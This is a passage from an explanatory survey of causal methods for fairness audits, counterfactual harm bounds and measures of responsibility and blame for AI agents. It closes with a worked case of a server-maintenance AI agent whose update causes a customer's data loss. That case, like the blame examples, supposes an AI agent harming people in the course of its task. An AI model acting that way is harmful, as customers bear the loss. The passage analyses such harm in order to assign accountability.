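| Robust to hidden confounding | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from having any fairness constraint at all. Allowing for hidden confounding made more difference to the direct effect, although the second predictor's bounds on that effect varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The bounds contained the true effects as long as Γ was large enough.

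They also predicted sentences for drug offenders from a survey of US prisoners. A standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, and the robust model predicted similar sentences for both groups. The method does not allow for a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome, so it would not answer Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley study.

### Varying the graph

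In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) measure how much a fairness audit depends on the causal graph. They resample the data many times, run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample and collect every graph compatible with the algorithm's output. For each graph, they fit a causal model, change everyone's protected attribute and count how many of a classifier's decisions switch.

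The results depend heavily on background knowledge. In one simulation, an average of 21% of negative decisions switched, with a range of 0–60%. Giving the algorithm just one assumption, that nothing causes the protected attribute, raised the average to 58% and narrowed the range to 50–67%. Forbidding one particular arrow instead reduced the average to 0.4%.

They also trained three classifiers on the COMPAS data without race as an input, and required that race, age and sex come before criminal records in the graph. A logistic regression classed some white defendants as unlikely to reoffend, and 26.5% of them (range 24.5% to 29.1%) would have been classed as likely to reoffend if they had been Black. By contrast, Rho and colleagues judged COMPAS scores to be counterfactually fair with respect to race, using a graph in which race had no effect on the score. The two audits examined different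 predictors, but both conclusions depend on whether the auditor assumes that race can influence a criminal record.

For another classifier, the figure was 28.8% and the range was 28.8% to 28.8%. That precision is misleading because every model in the collection has linear equations, fixed error terms and no hidden confounding. The range therefore reflects only sampling variation and uncertainty about the graph.

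| Method | What it varies | What it keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Whether ranks stay the same or reverse | One background factor per feature, no hidden confounding |
| Russell and colleagues | The model, within a list | Whatever the listed models share |
| Kim and colleagues | The mechanism | The prior over models |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Hidden confounding between features | The graph and additive noise |
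| Schröder and colleagues | Hidden confounding of the attribute | The graph, with no hidden common cause of mediator and outcome |
| Valério and colleagues | The graph | Linear equations, additive noise, no hidden confounding |

### A single parameter for harm

In a randomised trial of one action, the last three methods in the table have nothing to vary. If the outcome is survival, the trial leaves only one number unknown, the correlation r between a patient's two potential outcomes, Y_0 and Y_1. With survival rates of p0 without treatment and p1 with it, the share of patients harmed is

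P(Y_0 = 1, Y_1 = 0) = p0(1 − p1) − r√(p0(1 − p0)p1(1 − p1))

The first term is the harm if the two outcomes are independent. The second subtracts their covariance, because the treatment can kill fewer patients when more of them would survive with or without it.

For the two treatments that both raise survival from 50% to 80%, this gives

harm = 0.1 − 0.2r

Here r must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, because a value outside this range would make the share of some type of patient negative. In the original example, r is 0.5 for Treatment 1 and 0 for Treatment 2.

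Few doctors have an opinion about r, the correlation between potential outcomes, but it can be translated into two death rates under treatment. The rate is 0.2 − 0.4r among patients who would have survived without treatment and 0.2 + 0.4r among those who would have died without it. The last column of the table shows the score that an agent with λ = 2 gives to treatment. The same agent gives a score of 0.5 to withholding treatment.

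| r | Harm | Deaths if treated, among those who would survive untreated | Deaths if treated, among those who would die untreated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.20 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| −0.25 | 0.15 | 30% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 20% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 10% | 30% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 40% | 0.8 |

The agent should treat patients unless r is below −0.25. An r that low would mean the treatment is more than three times as deadly for patients who would have recovered unaided as for those who would not. The same agent left everyone untreated when it used the upper bound on harm, because that bound assumes r = −0.5. If experts find a threefold difference implausible, the agent can treat everyone without knowing r exactly.

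People who know how the disease and the drug kill are best placed to judge the value of r. If frail patients are more likely to die of either, r is positive. If a strong immune response clears the disease but also causes fatal reactions to the drug, r is negative. A company that sells the drug may know its chemistry best, but it has a reason to favour a high value of r.

Several kinds of evidence can help:

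- **Covariates.** The blood test that divided patients into a stronger and a weaker half narrows r to between 0.15 and 0.5 for Treatment 1, and to between −0.25 and 0.25 for Treatment 2.
- **Repeated treatment.** For a recurring condition such as migraine, a crossover trial with no carryover could come close to showing both outcomes for the same patient. This is impossible when the outcome is death.
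- **Laboratory work.** Discovering what causes the fatal reactions would let doctors check whether the patients at risk are the ones who would have recovered unaided.

Without such evidence, an expert's estimate of r is hard to trust. Forecasters can improve by comparing their predictions with what happens, but nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. An analyst should therefore report the value of r at which the decision changes, as well as the expert's best guess.

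### Assuming that nobody is harmed

Under monotonicity, treatment never kills anyone who would have survived without it. This identifies the share harmed as zero, but the analyst has assumed that answer, not measured it. The assumption is more informative about benefit because, combined with the trial data, it implies that treatment saves exactly p1 − p0 = 30% of patients.

Trial data can sometimes refute monotonicity, as when the blood test results show that Treatment 2 lowered survival in the stronger half of patients. But a treatment that raised survival in every recorded subgroup could still harm some patients.

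Assuming that ranks are preserved creates a similar but less obvious problem. If outcomes are ranked by utility, pairing the best outcomes under treatment with the best outcomes without it always gives the lowest expected harm that the trial results allow. If treatment raises survival, that harm is again zero. In the salary example, the assumption also gives the most favourable conclusion, that the salaries are fair. An employer or drug company that proposes this assumption is therefore choosing the one that suits it best.

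### Two assumptions for decision support

Straitouri and colleagues use monotonicity in a less circular way, to estimate how often a shortlist makes experts wrong when they would have been right alone. They compare two assumptions:

- **Counterfactual monotonicity:** if the correct answer is on both a longer and a shorter list, and the shorter list contains nothing that is not on the longer one, an expert who would succeed with the longer list would also succeed with the shorter one.
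- **Interventional monotonicity:** under the same conditions, experts are at least as likely to succeed with the shorter list.

Counterfactual monotonicity is an assumption about the same expert facing the same case twice under identical conditions, so no experiment can verify it. It implies that a shortlist does harm only when it leaves out a correct answer that the expert would have chosen without it. Researchers can count such cases from records of experts working alone, so under this assumption the data determine how much harm a shortlist does.

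Interventional monotonicity only compares success rates, so researchers can test it by giving experts lists of different lengths. It gives a range for the harm. The lower limit is the harm under counterfactual monotonicity, and the upper limit adds the cases in which the expert is wrong alone but the correct answer is on the shortlist. The upper limit holds because, under this assumption, experts make no more mistakes with the list than without it when the correct answer is on the list. In such cases, the mistakes that count as harm therefore cannot outnumber the mistakes that experts make alone.

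Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a shortlist would leave out the correct diagnosis for 5 of those 80. The shortlist includes the correct diagnosis for 16 of the other 20. The harm is 5% under counterfactual monotonicity and between 5% and 21% under interventional monotonicity. A hospital that tolerates harm to up to 10% of patients could use the shortlist only if it accepted counterfactual monotonicity, which is untestable.

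The upper limit can be much too high. A list of every possible diagnosis would change nothing and so do no harm, but the formula would still give an upper limit of 20%, the doctor's own error rate.

Straitouri and colleagues use these results to choose shortlist lengths that keep the average harm below a level the user sets. They tested the approach on predictions from two studies with human participants and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Shorter lists remove more of the wrong answers an expert might choose, but also leave out the correct answer more often.

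## Responsibility and blame for AI agents

When an AI agent acts and someone suffers a loss, an investigator may want to know whether the loss would have happened without the action, how much the action raised the risk of such a loss, and what the agent believed would happen. Experiments can answer only the question about risk, because it compares outcome distributions under different actions. The first question involves a cross-world quantity, because it compares what happened to this person with what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Even a perfect causal model of the world would not reveal the agent's beliefs.

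### Responsibility when the facts are known

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter made the difference, yet each of the eleven contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, count a vote as a cause if the result would have depended on it after some change to the other facts. Had five of the other voters switched sides, the score would have been 6–5 and any remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

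1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes needed. Each voter therefore has responsibility 1/6 for an 11–0 win and 1 for a 6–5 win. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

People seem to judge in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of psychological research, describes experiments on how people assign responsibility within a group. This measure predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did.

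The definition assumes that the investigator knows all the relevant facts and structural equations. That is reasonable for an election with public rules, but not for a patient in the two-coin trial who took the treatment and died. The treatment's responsibility for the death is 0 in the no-effect model and 1 in the reversal model, and no trial can show which model is right.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the expected responsibility of its action, over the causal models and facts that the agent thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that in law, what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know.

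When an agent's only choice is whether to treat a patient, its degree of blame for a death equals the expected harm, calculated from its own beliefs. Suppose two agents give Treatment 2, which raises survival from 50% to 80%. One believes the fatal allergy is equally common in patients who would have recovered unaided and in those who would not, so its blame is 0.1. The other believes only patients who would have died anyway have the allergy, so its blame is 0. Both agents make the same choice and would predict the same results for any trial of the treatment.

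### Blameworthiness as an increase in risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a measure that treats these two agents alike. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome, let

δ = max{0, P(outcome | do(a)) − P(outcome | do(a′))}

The probabilities are the agent's beliefs before acting. The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

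δ × (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, and N is a number larger than any such cost. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across the alternative actions, so there is no need to choose a default action.

Suppose a runaway trolley will kill six people if nobody acts. Pulling a lever would not save the first five, but would cut the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. If pulling the lever costs nothing, someone who does nothing has blameworthiness 0 for each of the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. The cost term covers cases like Bob's. He could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so few people would blame him, even though δ is 1.

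δ is an interventional criterion, because it uses only outcome probabilities under each action. If there are only two actions, it equals the lower Tian and Pearl bound on the share of people harmed. Both agents that gave Treatment 2 therefore have blameworthiness 0 for a patient's death, since neither Treatment 1 nor withholding treatment would have made death less likely. For the marksmen, δ is 1/10, the same as their degree of blame, because shooting at the prisoner could not have saved him. In a simple choice like these, the two measures differ only if the agent believes that its action would save some people and kill others.

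The cost term can reintroduce a cross-world quantity. To isolate an action's cost, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a world in which the cost variables take the values they would have after that action, while the agent does what it would otherwise have done. Like the natural direct effect, this combines two actions in one outcome. It causes no difficulty when the cost is fixed in advance, such as a known fee.

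An investigator may not know what the agent believed. But if the standard is what the agent should have known, and the agent had access to trial results, the investigator can calculate δ from those results.

### Dividing responsibility between agents

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two driverless cars approaching a snowy junction. They will crash unless at least one stops. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

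Mu and Najib divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a total that several parties produced together. They keep some cars' actions as they actually happened and assume that the other cars do everything possible to avoid a crash.

| Cars that do not brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

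By not braking, the first car raises the probability of a crash by 0.48 if the second car brakes and by 0.8 if it does not. Its responsibility is the average of these two increases, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, because a 0.12 risk of a crash would remain even if both cars braked. The first car gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. If the second car could always stop, its share would rise to 0.6 and the first car's would fall to 0.4.

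Mu and Najib call this counterfactual responsibility, but every number in the calculation is the probability of a crash under specified actions, so their measure is interventional too. Engineers could estimate it on a test track. In this example, they could also work out the probability that braking would have prevented this particular crash. A crash was certain if neither car braked, so the crash is no evidence of how slippery the road was, and the first car would have prevented it by braking with probability 0.8. If the cars had swerved instead, and swerving sometimes avoided a crash, the crash rates would generally give only a range for this probability.

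*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did. If agents lack information, the agent must also have known how to prevent the outcome. Someone who draws the wrong straw could have drawn the other, but is not responsible because they had no way of knowing which was which.

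This test can leave nobody responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of US states where a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a condemned prisoner. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither alone could have prevented the execution. An AI agent and a human supervisor who must both approve a medical claim would be in the same position if both wrongly refused it. Jiang and Naumov contrast such gaps with a case in which two factories kill the fish in a river only if both pollute it, so either factory could have saved the fish.

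Applying the four measures to these examples gives different answers:

| Measure | Board and governor both refuse | Both factories pollute |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, δ, if each was sure what the other would do | 0 each | 1 each |
| Mu and Najib | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Naumov and Tao | Neither is responsible | Both are responsible |

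More data would not resolve these disagreements, because the rules are fully known in both cases. People have to decide which measure suits their purpose. For instance, a regulator that wants someone to answer for every wrongful refusal could not use Naumov and Tao's test unless it changed the approval process. Naumov and Tao prove that when every agent can see all earlier decisions, there are no gaps if and only if the process always reaches a point where one agent can impose either outcome.

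None of this settles whether an AI system can be blamed. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for its actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. An investigator would then need to know what those people believed, as well as what the system did.

### What behaviour reveals about an AI system's beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what an observer can infer about an AI system's beliefs without looking inside it. They assume the system has an internal SCM, or world model, and makes the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume the system is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts how often each outcome follows each decision in the environment where the observer watches the system.

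These assumptions still leave many possible world models. In one example, a medical AI chooses between drug A and drug B. Two world models give the same blood pressure and the same recovery under each drug for every patient. But if something raised everyone's blood pressure, drug A would help 20% of patients and drug B 80% in the first model, while drug A would help 80% and drug B 40% in the second. An observer who has watched the AI only under normal conditions can't tell which drug it would choose if blood pressure rose.

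#### Perceived fairness

Bellot and colleagues then ask whether the AI believes that its decisions are fair. Let X be the protected attribute and d a decision, and let Y be 1 if the person does well and 0 otherwise. For people with attribute x0 and other features c, the perceived fairness gap is

E[Y_{d,x1} | x0, c] − E[Y_d | x0, c]

where the averages come from the AI's world model. The gap is zero if the AI believes that these people would have done equally well after the same decision with attribute x1. If m is the share of them who do well after decision d, the gap can be anything from −m to 1 − m.

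For example, suppose an AI system grants loans and 70% of the women who get one benefit from it. The gap for these women is then between −0.7 and 0.3. Whatever the percentage, the interval has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

The observer sees how women and men fare after each decision, but never how a woman would have fared as a man. The AI might believe that all of these women would have benefited as men, or that none would have, and still make the same predictions about the observed outcomes. Bellot and colleagues allow the AI's world model to include any amount of hidden confounding between sex and outcomes. When Wu and colleagues added a hidden common cause, their intervals also had a width of 1.

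If c contains only features that sex does not affect, an experiment on sex would remove the uncertainty. The observer could solve for the missing average the same way we found the survival rate that untreated patients in the invented hospital would have had with the drug. If the observer instead assumed that the world model has no hidden confounding, they could use the average outcome for men with the same features.

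This result concerns beliefs about the consequences of a fixed decision. An auditor could still change the sex stated in an application and check whether the decision changes, as in the experiment Pearl imagined for Berkeley.

In an appendix, Bellot and colleagues consider direct discrimination, the difference the AI believes the attribute would make if an experimenter fixed everyone's other features at c. They derive bounds on this difference and contrast them with the unconstrained fairness gap. But the interval between the bounds has width 2 − P(c), where P(c) is the share of people who have features c. The interval is therefore at least 1 wide, and it too always includes zero.

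#### Perceived harm

An observer can learn more about the harm an AI believes it causes. Bellot and colleagues define this harm as the share of people who, according to the AI's world model, would do well under a default decision but badly under the decision in question. The observer sees outcomes under both decisions, and a grounded AI's model has the same success rates as the observed outcomes. Only the model's pairing of the two outcomes within each person remains unknown, so the Tian and Pearl inequalities bound the share.

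The inequalities printed in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* bound the share of people who would do well under both decisions, which does not match this definition. For a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%, they would put the harm between 0.3 and 0.5, although only 20% of treated patients die. The correct range is 0 to 0.2.

The contrast with fairness still holds after this correction. If a decision lowers the success rate, a grounded AI must believe that the decision harms some people. Outcome data can therefore show that the AI expected to cause harm, but not that it believed it was being unfair.

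The AI's choices do not narrow the range, because an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm. The choices of a harm-averse agent would reveal more. Suppose we know that an agent uses the harm-penalised utility with λ = 2, and it withholds a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%. It must believe that the treatment harms at least 15% of patients, because otherwise treatment would have scored higher.

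All of this depends on the AI being grounded. An agent given false information about a drug, for example, may be wrong about how often patients recover. Bellot and colleagues show that small errors widen the ranges without making them useless. In the example with high blood pressure, drug B's perceived advantage over drug A is between −0.4 and 0.8 if the AI is grounded. If its predicted frequencies can be off by up to 0.1 in total, the range is −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI is pursuing a goal unrelated to the outcome that the observer measures, its behaviour does not constrain this advantage.

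Beliefs also matter for judging intention. Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes an "intention quotient" for judging after the fact whether an autonomous system's harmful behaviour was intentional.

### A data loss after an update

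Suppose an AI agent maintains servers for small companies. It installs an update on one customer's server, and the customer loses data within a week. The operator had tested the update in a randomised trial on thousands of similar servers. Within a week, 12% of the servers with the update lost data, compared with 8% of those without it. An investigator could report three results.

**Risk increase.** The update raised the risk of data loss by 4 percentage points. This estimate is valid if the trial is a good guide to servers like this one, and it requires no assumption about individual servers. The increase justifies withdrawing the update if the update has no offsetting benefits. It also supports a claim against the operator for aggregate losses. If the agent updated 10,000 servers, about 1,200 would lose data, 400 more than without the update. A court could make the operator pay each of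 the 1,200 customers a third of their loss, without deciding whose data the update had destroyed.

If the agent knew these rates, the risk increase also gives its blameworthiness. Compared with doing nothing, δ is 0.04. Suppose the agent could have cut the risk to 1% by making a backup first. Compared with that alternative, δ is 0.11, and the agent's blameworthiness is 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099 if the backup costs one unit more than just installing the update and N is 10. If someone had told the agent that the update was harmless, and the agent had no reason to doubt this, δ relative to doing nothing would be zero, and the investigator should look at whoever supplied the information.

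The probability that this customer would have kept their data without the update is between 33% and 100%. The lower limit is 4/12 because the update must have caused at least 4 of every 12 losses. The interval rules out the claim that the update almost certainly made no difference. But it does not show that the update more likely than not made the difference, as a civil court would usually require.

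**Sensitivity curve.** Let s be the probability that a server that would have lost data without the update would also lose it with the update. Of every 100 updated servers, 12 lose data, and 8s of these would have lost it anyway. The probability that the update made the difference is therefore

1 − 8s/12

| s | Servers harmed by the update, per 100 | Probability that it made the difference |
|---|---|---|
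| 1 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 67% |
| 0 | 12 | 100% |

The customer wins on the balance of probabilities only if s is below 0.75, meaning that the update prevents more than a quarter of the losses that would otherwise have happened. The more losses the update prevents, the more it must have caused to produce the same total, so the customer has to argue that the update is good at preventing data loss, and the operator has to argue that it is not. The trial cannot settle this, but engineers who know what the update does may be able to.

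### Getting closer to a verdict

More detailed data might make the argument unnecessary. Suppose half the servers in the trial had healthy disks and half had worn ones:

| Disk | Loss without update | Loss with update | Probability that the update made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1% | 9% | 89% to 100% |
| Worn | 15% | 15% | 0% to 100% |

If the customer's disk was healthy, the update probably caused the loss, whatever the value of s, but if the disk was worn, the trial provides no evidence about this customer's case.

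Records of what happened outside the trial may also help, as they did for the invented hospital. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) discusses an example in which an experiment alone is consistent with no counterfactual harm, but adding non-experimental data raises the lower bound to 0.21. An AI agent's records would add less than the hospital's if they included everything the agent saw, because an investigator could then use that information directly to divide up the trial results.

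The logs might also show that the update's own script deleted the files. We would then know how the customer lost the data, but not whether a worn disk would have failed later that week and destroyed the same files. If it would have, the loss did not depend on the update. Chockler and Halpern's definition would still give the update responsibility 1/2, because the loss would have depended on it if the disk had been sound.

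If the operator saved a copy of the server from just before the update, engineers can run it without the update and see whether the data survive. This comes close to observing both outcomes for the same server, which doctors cannot do for a patient. But a yes-or-no verdict still depends on assuming that the customer's activity, the network traffic and any hardware faults would have been the same that week without the update. Engineers can replay whatever they recorded, but they cannot check this assumption for anything the update might have changed, such as how the customer used the server afterwards.
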